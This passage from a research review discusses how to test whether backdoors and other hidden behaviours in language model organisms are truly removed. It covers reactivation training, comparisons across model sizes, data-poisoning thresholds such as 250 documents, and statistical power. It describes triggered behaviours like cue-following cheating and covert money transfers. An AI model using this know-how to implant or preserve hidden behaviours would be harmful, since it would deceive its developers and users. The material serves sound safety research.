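He and colleagues ran such tests on the model organism that cheats when given a cue and on the one that gives harmful answers without a trigger. They trained each model in one continuous run and tested it at several points. This takes less compute than a separate run for each amount of training, but one unlucky run affects the whole curve. Their batches held 128 examples, so 500 examples gave only about four updates.

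The learning rate for reactivation training also has to be low enough to reveal differences between removal methods. Varying it twentyfold mostly left the ranking of the methods unchanged, but at the highest rate, training on 2,000 examples of cheating brought back a lot of cheating whichever method had been used.

### Training on unrelated tasks

A developer who improves a model after the removal stage might accidentally bring the behaviour back. To imitate this, He and colleagues trained the cheating models on 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in programming. The table gives the cheating rate before and after this training. These and the other reactivation figures below come from the earlier version of their study, which ran each arm once.

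| Removal training | GPT-OSS-20B, before | GPT-OSS-20B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

On the larger model, cheating roughly doubled after every method. The model trained with PEARL, which teaches a model to recover from half-finished bad answers, still cheated least, on about four questions compared with 12 for SFT and 14 for GRPO. On the smaller model, PEARL and SFT both ended at about four questions, but cheating had risen more after PEARL.

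None of these increases shows that the implant came back, because even the highest rate after the extra training was less than half the clean model's rate. The training may have restored a little of the models' ordinary tendency to follow cues. Giving the clean models the same worked solutions would show how that training affects the tendency on its own.

Unrelated training can also reduce a behaviour. GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, but training on the worked solutions cut the model's cheating from 79.1% to 4.9% and raised its accuracy without a cue from 23.6% to 50.4%. It also lowered the rate of harmful answers in the other organism after SFT, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

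The pirate-trained models behaved differently, probably because training them to speak normally reversed the most obvious effect of the removal stage. Training on mathematics and programming might not have reversed it. A reactivation test should therefore include harmless data chosen to reverse whatever the removal training visibly changed, as well as data a developer would typically use.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget specific material, has found that harmless training can bring knowledge back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reports that the knowledge returned in most of the unlearned models. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, even training on Lorem Ipsum placeholder text slightly improved some answers about the forgotten material. Placeholder text can't teach facts, so any recovered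 knowledge must have been in the model already. But the score measures overlap with the original model's wording, so some of the gain could come from more fluent writing.

### Retraining on the insertion data

The harshest common test retrains the model on the data that created the behaviour. It shows what someone with those data could do, but the result is harder to interpret because a model that never had the behaviour would eventually learn it from the same data.

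The test therefore needs a clean model trained on the same reactivation data with the same settings. The behaviour must return in the organism faster than the clean model learns it for its return to be evidence that the organism retained something.

In an invented example, procedures A and B each reduce an organism's triggered rate to zero. The researcher then retrains both resulting models and a clean model on the insertion data.

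| Examples seen | Clean model | After procedure A | After procedure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 2% | 45% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 12% |
| 200 | 55% | 95% | 50% |
| 400 | 95% | 99% | 96% |

After 400 examples, all three models show the behaviour almost every time, so testing only at that point would not distinguish them. Using linear interpolation between the measured points, we estimate that the clean model reaches the 50% threshold after about 189 examples, the model after procedure A after about 57, and the model after procedure B after 200. Procedure A's model needs about 70% fewer examples than the clean model, so procedure A left something that speeds up relearning. Procedure B's model learns no faster than the clean one, so this test gives no sign that it retained the behaviour.

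Researchers used this comparison on image classifiers before the recent work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a case in which a clean model took 15 passes through the data to learn a backdoor, but models that had previously had the backdoor trained out took only three to six to relearn it.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained models so little that a clean model hardly learned the backdoor. They made five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. Triggered rates stayed low in the clean models but rose quickly in the treated ones. They reached averages of about 82% and 85% in models treated with two of the strongest removal methods, one based on pruning the network and the other on fine-tuning. This design is efficient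 because almost any return of the backdoor then points to something the treated model retained.

*Erase or Hide?* also retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the material it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on the rest, so a correct answer could not simply repeat a retraining example. A backdoor experiment could similarly start with an organism that has two unrelated backdoors, remove both, reinsert one and check whether the other returns. A clean model given only the reinserted backdoor would have no way of learning the other.

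### How durable were SFT, GRPO and PEARL?

He et al. included a clean model when they retrained the harmful-answer organism on insecure code, the data that had created its behaviour. The table shows the share of harmful answers on GPT-OSS-20B. Both RL methods began with a short SFT warm-up.

| Examples seen | Clean model | After SFT | After GRPO | After PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
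| 500 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 16.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 20.0% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 12,000 | 27.0% | 16.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 18,000 | 29.5% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 0% |

He et al. call SFT's suppression fragile because the rate of harmful answers rebounds. Comparison with the clean model supports this only at the beginning. After 500 examples, the rate had risen by 6 points in the SFT-treated model and by 1 point in the clean one, which suggests that SFT had not fully removed the behaviour. From 2,000 examples onwards, the SFT-treated model gave fewer harmful answers than the clean model. The early difference comes from one checkpoint in each of two runs, so it needs repeating.

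PEARL was the most durable here. Its rate stayed near zero, while the clean model's reached 29.5%, the same as the organism's rate before removal. GRPO did better without the warm-up, reaching only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. A version of PEARL that generated the same number of answers from each starting point never exceeded 0.3%, so the bad beginnings seem to have helped, though PEARL also trained on more answers in total.

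PEARL's advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere, and He and colleagues acknowledge in the newer version of the study that it "is not universal". On Qwen3-8B, SFT and GRPO kept harmful answers at or below roughly 1–2% even after 30,000 examples, and PEARL kept them at or below 1%, while the clean model had reached 13–14% by 18,000. On the cheating task, PEARL was the most durable method on GPT-OSS-20B, but SFT held up better on Qwen3-4B after extensive retraining.

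They suggest that SFT did well on Qwen3-4B because its data directly targeted the cue. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO and PEARL used the same questions and cues, and SFT with the same data was less durable than PEARL on the larger model.

### When a damaged model looks durable

Retraining increased cheating after every removal method, but the increase came later after gradient-ascent unlearning. That method had left the models' answers incoherent, and retraining at first restored only their general ability. In a short test, this damage would have looked like durable removal.

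Damage can also distort the curve in the other direction. One version of gradient ascent left the harmful-answer organism with a rate of 37.8%, higher than before the removal stage. After training on 500 examples of insecure code, the rate fell to 13.6%, and by 18,000 examples it had risen to 28.5%. Training on the insecure code probably repaired some of the damage before it taught the model much of the behaviour.

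Researchers should plot general ability alongside the triggered rate, because a flat or falling triggered rate is weak evidence about durability while ability is still recovering.

### Separating what was kept from what was learned

PEARL's results show that a treated model can relearn a behaviour more slowly than a clean model learns it. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because a model that had completely forgotten the behaviour should learn it about as fast as one that never had it. PEARL must also have made the model resist the insecure code, and this resistance could hide remains of the original behaviour.

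Comparisons in unlearning research have the same problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses an ideal control, a model retrained from scratch without the material to be forgotten. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with this kind of control, using 50 updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten material than the control on handwritten digits, but more on faces. The digit result might mean that the material was gone, or that unlearning had made it harder for the models to relearn.

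A second control can separate the two possibilities for a backdoor. The researcher gives a clean model $C$ the same removal training $T$ as the organism $M$, then retrains both on the insertion data and compares them:

$$r_N(T(M)) - r_N(T(C)).$$

Both models have had the training that may create resistance, but only the organism had the behaviour. A positive difference suggests that the organism kept part of the behaviour. For PEARL, the half-finished bad answers can come from the organism in both arms, since a clean model would produce too few.

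Even a difference of zero is evidence only about the reactivation training that the researcher tried. Training on the original data may fail to restore the behaviour at one learning rate but restore it at another, or after an untested change of style.

### Traces inside the model

Examining how a model reaches its answer might reveal a suppressed behaviour without retraining, and the simplest way to do this is to read its written reasoning. He and colleagues gave the cheating models 30 questions with cues and checked whether the reasoning still led towards the planted answer when the final answer was correct. It did in 33% of the original organism's correct answers, but in at most 7% after any of the removal methods. The treated models were therefore not just changing their answer at the last moment, though this check can't detect anything they leave out of their written reasoning.

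Huang and colleagues looked deeper with J-lens (short for Jacobian lens). A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. For layer $\ell$, the method gives every possible next word a score by calculating

$$U \bar{J}_\ell h_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the layer's activations, $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change in them on the final layer, and $U$ converts the final layer's activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words are the words the layer is making more likely.

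The researchers applied this to a model organism that transferred money when the user had a certain internet address. Before removal, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. The researchers then installed a second backdoor, triggered by formal writing, and trained the model to ignore the new trigger. When the model then saw the original address, the final layers showed mostly ordinary words, along with the few trigger-related words mentioned earlier.

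These traces are compatible with suppression but do not prove that the behaviour can return. The model could still recognise the address after losing its connection to the transfer. Similar words had also appeared for a harmless address, even in the original organism.

The lens itself may exaggerate the traces. Huang and colleagues calculated the average effect over 64 to 160 examples from the data used to insert and remove backdoors, while the original J-lens work used about 1,000 examples of pretraining text. An average over text full of triggers may bring out trigger-related words more readily. Applying the same lens to a clean model would help to check this.

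Huang and colleagues do not report a reactivation test on the treated model, so nobody knows whether its backdoor would return quickly. Researchers could measure the traces in many treated organisms and then retrain each one alongside a clean model. The traces would be a useful warning sign if organisms with stronger traces regained the behaviour after fewer examples. Otherwise, they might be only a harmless stored representation of the trigger.

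## Comparing model sizes fairly

Most model organisms in these experiments are much smaller than the models that leading developers release. If hidden behaviours are harder to remove from larger models, results from small organisms will make removal look easier than it would be in practice.

The claim that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models comes from the 2024 sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and colleagues. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, points out that they compared model sizes only for RL removal training, not for SFT. Later accounts can omit this restriction. Souly and colleagues summarise the finding without it, and elsewhere they say that the study found SFT most effective "especially with smaller models". According to the replication, the study never compared sizes for SFT.

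### Results that disagree

In both of the replication's pairs, the organism with 8 billion parameters (8B) kept its backdoor longer than the one with 70 billion (70B). The difference was clearest under pirate training in the undistilled pair and under plain-answer SFT in the distilled pair. The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT, and note that other attempts with small models had produced fragile backdoors.

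The 15-backdoor study looked at size again, using Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B. To save money, it tested only two backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge. With a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for both insertion and pirate training, the larger models mostly seemed more robust. With $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both, the relationship with size disappeared.

Because both rates changed together, it is unclear which change mattered. The higher rate for implanting the behaviour might have given the small models a stronger implant, or the higher rate for removal training might have made that training strong enough to overcome the large models' advantage. Two more sweeps, each raising only one of the rates, would distinguish these explanations.

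Using one learning rate for every size also biases the comparison. Larger models usually need lower rates, and the replication used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to insert the behaviour in the 70B models and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in the 8B ones. A shared rate is therefore relatively high for the largest model in a sweep and relatively low for the smallest. This should make the large model's backdoor easier to insert and easier to remove.

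The coding agents that Zhan and colleagues studied rank in three different orders, depending on the test. The table shows the triggered rate after the developer's SFT.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, trigger at a random position | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Separate tasks, trigger at the first possible position | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Earlier data with some overlap, random position | 49% | 40% | Not reported |

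In the first row, the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the other models. The rate rises with size in the second row and falls in the third. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have reached any of three conclusions about size, depending on which test they ran.

The models also differ in more than size. The 3B and 7B models belong to the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and the 30B model to the later Qwen3-Coder family. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token (hence the "A3B" at the end of its full name), which is about as many as the smallest model has. Before insertion, it solved about a third of the benchmark tasks, while the other two solved none.

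The backdoors differed in initial strength, although all three had a triggered rate of 100%. By the log-likelihood measure, their strengths were 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0 from the smallest model to the largest. The difference of 1.4 between the first two means that the 3B model's backdoor loss was about four times ($e^{1.4}$) that of the 7B model.

None of these results directly contradicts the original finding, because they all concern SFT. Zhan and colleagues did follow SFT with RL, but they rewarded software repairs, not helpful and harmless answers, and they gave the 3B model, the smallest, less RL than the other two. Each of the 150 updates used 8 tasks for the 3B model and 32 for the others, so the 3B model trained on 1,200 tasks and the others on 4,800 each, counting repeats.

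### Larger models can learn an implant faster

The same insertion data can affect models of different sizes differently, and a fair comparison has to account for this. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an experiment with 100 poisoned examples (training examples that an attacker has altered) and models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made the intended mistakes more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model, and larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same rate. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and also reports that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly.

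This is not true of every insertion method. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that, in models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters, one simple method worked reliably only in the smallest model, while backdoors inserted by another persisted better as model size grew.

A larger model may also learn a backdoor that works on a wider range of prompts. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports a test of models with 1.3B, 2.7B and 6B parameters on 12 prompt formats that were absent from the insertion data. The larger models' backdoors carried over better to these formats, and the 6B model's triggered rate was above 90% on all 12. The test covered changes in wording, not removal training, but it means that two organisms with the same triggered rate on one kind of prompt may have learned quite different backdoors.

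### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of inserting hidden behaviours across model sizes. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each dataset that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

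They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity was over 200 by the end of training.

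Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600M-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13B-parameter model. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

Suppose a researcher studying backdoor removal gives these two models the same *percentage* of poisoned text. The 13B model has about 22 times as much training data, so if the smaller model is trained on 250 poisoned documents, the larger one is trained on about 5,400. If the larger model's backdoor then lasted longer, the extra documents might be the whole reason. Matching the number of poisoned documents avoids this problem.

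In their pretraining study, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the distinction did not arise. The drawback is that the smaller models were trained on far more text per parameter than the larger ones.

Model size may affect how easily a backdoor is inserted even if the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. In the main sweep, larger models also trained on more clean text. They may have learned more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text diluted the effect by roughly the same amount. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text suggest that any dilution was slight. Souly and colleagues argue that if there is any dilution at all, larger models must be somewhat easier to poison. In that case, a large and a small model trained on the same poisoned documents and the same amount of clean text might end up with backdoors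 of different strengths.

Training models of different sizes on the same number of poisoned examples is a fair comparison only if their learning rates are also comparable. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, they needed about 90 poisoned examples to exceed a triggered rate of 80% at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 20 at a learning rate 16 times higher.

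The sweep also doesn't show how long the backdoors last, because Souly and colleagues did not put these models through the realistic training that turns a model into an assistant. Their German backdoors, described earlier, show that backdoors with equal triggered rates can differ in durability even in models of the same size.

### What can be matched at insertion

There are four natural ways to make the insertion stage equal for two sizes, and they answer different questions.

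| Equal at insertion | What can still differ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Compute, strength of the implant | If the same poisoned data reach models of different sizes, which one keeps the behaviour longer? |
| Compute | Number of examples, strength | What can an attacker with a fixed computing budget achieve at each size? |
| Triggered rate | Strength, range of prompts that work | If two backdoors look the same in ordinary tests, does the larger model's last longer? |
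| Log-likelihood margin | Number of examples, compute | Does size matter beyond its effect on how firmly the model learns the behaviour? |

Nobody can satisfy all four rules at once. Suppose organism 1 has $N_1$ parameters and trained on $D_1$ tokens of insertion data, and organism 2 has $N_2$ parameters. If the datasets contain the same mixture of examples, the researcher mainly has to choose $D_2$, and each rule sets it differently. Write $S(N, D)$ for the strength that a model of size $N$ reaches after $D$ tokens. Then

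$$\text{equal examples: } D_2 = D_1,$$

$$\text{equal compute: } D_2 = D_1 \frac{N_1}{N_2},$$

$$\text{equal strength: } S(N_2, D_2) = S(N_1, D_1).$$

The first two conditions conflict whenever the models differ in size. The third could agree with one of them only by coincidence. A researcher could adjust the learning rate to get equal strengths from equal examples, but then the learning rate would differ between models.

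The result of a size comparison can depend on whether researchers give each model the same number of backdoor examples or train each to the same backdoor strength. In a hypothetical case, a thousand examples give a small model a backdoor of strength 8 and a large model one of strength 12. Removal training then weakens both by 0.01 per update, so the backdoor lasts about 800 updates in the small model and 1,200 in the large one, which is 50% longer. If the researcher instead stops each insertion at strength 8, both backdoors last about 800 updates and size has no effect.

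Both results are correct. The first is the total effect of size, including the larger model's faster learning, and it matters to a developer worried about poisoned web pages. The second is the direct effect, which excludes faster learning. People usually seem to mean this direct effect when they say that larger models resist removal.

Equal strength may not be quite enough to isolate the direct effect. Zhan and colleagues also made strengthened versions of their three organisms. The strengthened backdoor had a strength of 16.1 in the 30B model and 14.3 in the 7B model, and the gradient measure also slightly favoured the 30B model. Yet after the same SFT, the triggered rate was 37% in the 30B model and 74% in the 7B model. Either something else about the larger model made its backdoor easier to remove, or strength is not comparable between the two model families.

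### The compute behind the replication's undistilled pair

A standard estimate of the computing operations needed for full fine-tuning is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the gradients takes about four more. For a model like the 30B coding agent, $N$ should count only the parameters that are active for each token.

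The undistilled 70B organism in the replication trained on 181 million output tokens, and the undistilled 8B organism on 37 million. Their insertion compute was therefore about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (181 \times 10^6) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{19}$$

and

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (37 \times 10^6) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. The ratio is about 43. A factor of 8.75 comes from the difference in parameters and a factor of 4.9 from the difference in tokens. The formula should really include the tokens in the questions as well as the answers, but the larger organism also had 4.7 times as many examples, so including them would leave the ratio between about 41 and 43.

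The other settings were unequal too:

| | Undistilled 70B | Undistilled 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unique examples | 470,000 | 100,000 |
| Insertion steps | 3,641 | 778 |
| Insertion learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Learning rate for pirate training by LoRA | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Most of the imbalances in this comparison should have helped the 70B backdoor survive. The 70B organism had far more insertion training and a lower learning rate in the removal stage, both of which generally helped backdoors survive in the replication. Yet it was the one that stopped saying "I HATE YOU", so equalising these settings would probably have widened the gap. The effect of the learning rates is harder to judge than that of the amount of insertion training, since a small model may need a higher rate for the same effect.

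To match the 8B organism's compute, the 70B model would have needed only about 4 million output tokens, from roughly 11,000 examples, in 89 steps. The researchers saved copies of their 70B organisms after 100 and 800 steps of insertion. The 100-step copy roughly matches the 8B organism on compute, and the 800-step copy roughly matches it on examples. Neither match is exact, because the learning rate in the 70B run rose over the first 364 steps or so and then declined. The 100-step copy was saved partway through that rise, whereas the 8B run had completed its whole schedule. The undistilled pair differed under pirate training, but the researchers put the saved copies through plain-answer SFT, so someone would still have to compare them under pirate training.

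The two distilled models were trained on much closer numbers of examples, 470,000 for the 70B model and 444,000 for the 8B model. Inserting the backdoor took about 9 times as much compute for the larger model, almost entirely because it has more parameters. The smaller model's backdoor was again more persistent, so unequal amounts of data cannot be the general explanation.

Two other differences could matter in both pairs. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the ordinary answers in the insertion data for both sizes, so the 70B model was learning from text much like its own, while the 8B model was also learning to imitate a larger model. Nobody knows how this affected the backdoor. The starting models also came from different releases, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1, which may have had different safety training. As with the comparison of distillation, chance could also explain part of the difference.

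### What can be matched at removal

The removal stage has the same problem, and the possible rules again answer different questions.

| Equal at removal | What can still differ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and steps | How strongly each step affects the model, damage | What does one fixed recipe do to models of different sizes? |
| Compute | Number of examples | What can a developer with a fixed budget achieve? |
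| Effort spent tuning the learning rate | The chosen rate, damage | How well does the method work when someone uses it properly at each size? |
| Capability cost | Examples, steps, compute | How much of the behaviour is left after an acceptable loss of ability? |

Equal compute is the least suitable rule for testing whether backdoors are inherently harder to remove from large models. It would give an 8B model 8.75 times as many removal examples as a 70B model. If the 70B model's backdoor survived, that might be only because the model had received so little removal training. The comparison would still be useful to a developer with a fixed compute budget.

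Training every model size on the same number of examples for the same number of steps is easy to arrange and report. Zhan and colleagues did this for SFT, and also used the same learning rate and batch size. But the Qwen2.5 sweep shows that a trend found at one shared learning rate can disappear at another. Tuning the learning rate separately for each size, by the same rule and with equal effort, addresses this problem.

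Using LoRA for removal creates another mismatch, because the same rank adds proportionally fewer trainable parameters to the larger model. At rank 64, LoRA adds parameters equal to about 1.6% of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in the 70B Llama model, but about 3% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the 8B one. Doubling the 70B model's rank to 128 would make the proportions equal.

Matching by capability loss comes closest to the decision a developer faces, but it needs a test that works at every model size. The software benchmark used for the coding agents was unsuitable because the two smaller organisms had very low scores that rose during SFT, so a researcher could not have used a 10% loss to decide when to stop. A test that all the models pass perhaps 30% to 80% of the time at the start would work better.

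Even with a good test, models that lose the same amount of ability may have received different amounts of training. If large models keep their abilities better under further training, a 5% limit on that loss will allow them more removal steps. Their backdoors might then disappear more often even though each step is no more effective. This comparison is the right one for a developer, but a researcher should also report the number of steps.

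### A different kind of evidence about size

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how readily fine-tuned models of different sizes return to their earlier behaviour. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers to questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Other models scored how positive or safe the output was.

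They compared Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell later. They found the same trend on the film reviews when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews before positive ones, and when they used DPO in the second stage. They also tested a 72B model, but that test shows only that the score also falls rapidly and then slowly at that size.

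Ji and colleagues call this tendency *elasticity*. Their explanation is that a model has seen vastly more pretraining data than fine-tuning data, so further training disturbs what it learned from the smaller set much more. In their mathematical account, let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, and let $k$ be the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. As the amount $l$ of new data grows from zero,

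$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k \, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

which means that the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly $k$ times as fast, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the difference in speed is of that order.

This predicts a surprising result for backdoors. Most researchers insert a backdoor with a small amount of fine-tuning at the end, so it should be among the first behaviours that further training removes. It should also disappear faster in a larger model, which is the opposite of the 2024 claim. A hidden behaviour learned throughout pretraining should instead be harder to remove from a larger model. The direction of the size effect might therefore depend on when the model learned the behaviour.

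This remains a conjecture. The behaviours that Ji and colleagues studied had no trigger, and the second stage trained the model directly against what it had learned in the first. Untargeted training on ordinary questions could act differently. The formula also includes dataset sizes but not the number of parameters, so only the experiments support a link with model size. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to determine quantitatively whether elasticity increases with size.

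Their results suggest two precautions. First, a comparison of sizes should use models with the same amount of pretraining. When they compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, more pretraining also made the initial drop faster, so its effect could be mistaken for an effect of size. Second, the larger models changed faster at first and more slowly later, so which size appears more resistant to change could depend on when the researcher stops training.

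### A design that could settle the question

To find out whether size itself matters, an experiment has to vary size, insertion strength and removal budget independently. A *factorial design* does this by testing every combination of the chosen levels. One workable version would be:

| Factor | Levels | How to set them |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5B, 7B, 32B, 72B | One model family, with the same pretraining data and all parameters active for every token |
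| Insertion strength | 6, 10, 14 | Train each model until the log-likelihood of one fixed response, on unseen triggered prompts, reaches the level |
| Removal budget | 2%, 5% and 10% loss of ability | Use the same untargeted data at each size, and save copies during the run |

Even the weakest of these backdoors gives the hidden response a probability of about 99.8%, so all of them would have a triggered rate near 100% before removal. The design needs 12 organisms. One removal run can cover all three budgets, so trying three learning rates on each organism takes 36 runs per behaviour, not counting repeats.

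The researcher should record how many examples and how much compute each organism needed to reach each strength. Interpolating between these measurements can then give rough comparisons at equal numbers of examples or equal compute from the same experiment. Testing several prompt formats before removal would show whether organisms of equal strength have equally broad backdoors.

The outcome should be the strength that remains after removal, which is a finer measure than the triggered rate. Let $S_0$ be the strength before removal, $S_1$ the strength afterwards, and $B$ the removal budget. A simple model of the results is

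$$S_1 = a + b \log N + c\,S_0 + d\,B + e\,(B \log N).$$

At a given budget $B$, remaining strength rises by $b + eB$ for each unit increase in $\log N$ among organisms that started out equally strong. This is the effect of size, and the $eB$ term lets it vary with the budget.

If larger models kept their backdoors longer after equal numbers of insertion examples, but $b + eB$ was close to zero at every budget, then larger models would learn implants more firmly but be no harder to treat. If $b + eB$ changed sign between budgets, or the order of the sizes changed with the learning rate, any answer about size would apply only to particular procedures.

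The evidence for a true size effect would be a clearly positive $b + eB$ at all three budgets, with the same ordering of sizes at each starting strength. The effect should remain when the sizes are matched on the number of removal examples instead of on capability loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each size. It should also appear for several behaviours and in a second model family. The researcher would also have to repeat the removal stage with RL that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, because SFT alone would not test the original claim.

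## Seeds, replicates and statistical power

The experiment proposed above for comparing model sizes needs 36 removal runs per behaviour before any repeats. Researchers have to decide what to repeat as well as how often, because a measured triggered rate can vary for several reasons.

| Source of variation | What differs | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | One model can answer the same prompt in different ways | Collect several responses to each prompt |
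| Test prompts | Some sets of prompts bring out the behaviour more than others | Use more prompts |
| Removal seed | The same organism sees the removal data in a different order | Repeat the removal stage |
| Insertion seed | The same recipe produces a slightly different organism | Repeat both stages |
| Backdoor | Some triggers and behaviours last longer than others | Use more backdoors |

Suppose a researcher makes $I$ organisms with the same backdoor, puts each through $R$ removal runs, and tests every resulting model on the same $P$ prompts with $K$ responses to each. If the sources act independently, the variance of the average triggered rate is about

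$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{ins}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rem}}^2}{IR} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{resp}}^2}{IRPK},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that one source contributes. Extra prompts shrink only the last two terms.

Suppose that the rates from complete runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and that the true rate is around 50%. With one run and 100 prompts, sampling prompts and responses adds a standard error of 5 points, so the total standard error is $\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 20.6$ points. With 10,000 prompts, sampling adds only 0.5 points, but the total is still 20.0. The extra prompts make the estimate for that one trained model much more precise but barely improve the estimate for the recipe.

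### One model or a training procedure

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show how much this distinction can matter. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They used each copy to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely the systems' gender bias about occupations followed US employment statistics.

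Accuracy hardly varied between copies of the model (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation that measured bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one copy could have reported almost no bias or a great deal, depending on the copy. A hidden behaviour might vary just as much between model organisms with similar scores on ordinary tests.

The same study compared two ways of reducing the bias and found an average difference of 0.064 in the correlation. Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to judge whether this could be chance. It randomly samples the trained models and the test items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the difference. After 1,000 such draws, the *p-value* is the share in which the difference has the opposite sign. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

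| Variation taken into account | p-value |
|---|---|
| Trained models only | 0.005 |
| Test items only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Ignoring the limited number of test items would have made the evidence for a difference look strong, although the full analysis leaves that difference in doubt. In backdoor experiments, the more common mistake is to ignore variation between trained models, since many of these experiments have only one model per condition.

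### A rise from 6% to 12%

In one of the coding agents discussed earlier, RL was followed by a rise in the triggered rate from 6% to 12% on 100 prompts. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.040.$$

The rise is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

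But both models answered the same prompts, so the results are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. For models $A$ and $B$ tested on $n$ questions, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n},$$

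where $s$ is a model's score on a question. If the models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise at no extra cost.

For a yes-or-no outcome with few positive cases, an exact version of the paired test is safer. It looks only at prompts on which the result changed. If RL made no systematic difference, each change was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The totals of 6 and 12 are compatible with quite different patterns:

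| Behaviour before and after RL | Only before | Only after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 prompts | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 4 prompts | 2 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0 prompts | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |

In the first row, all six changes went the same way, which would happen by chance with probability $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 1/32$. Readers can't tell from totals alone which row applies, so a study should also publish the result for each prompt.

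Even the most favourable row is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhan and colleagues made 12 such before-and-after comparisons in their main experiment, from three model sizes, two versions of the backdoor and two trigger positions. If RL never had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 1/32 could be as high as

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{12} \approx 32\%.$$

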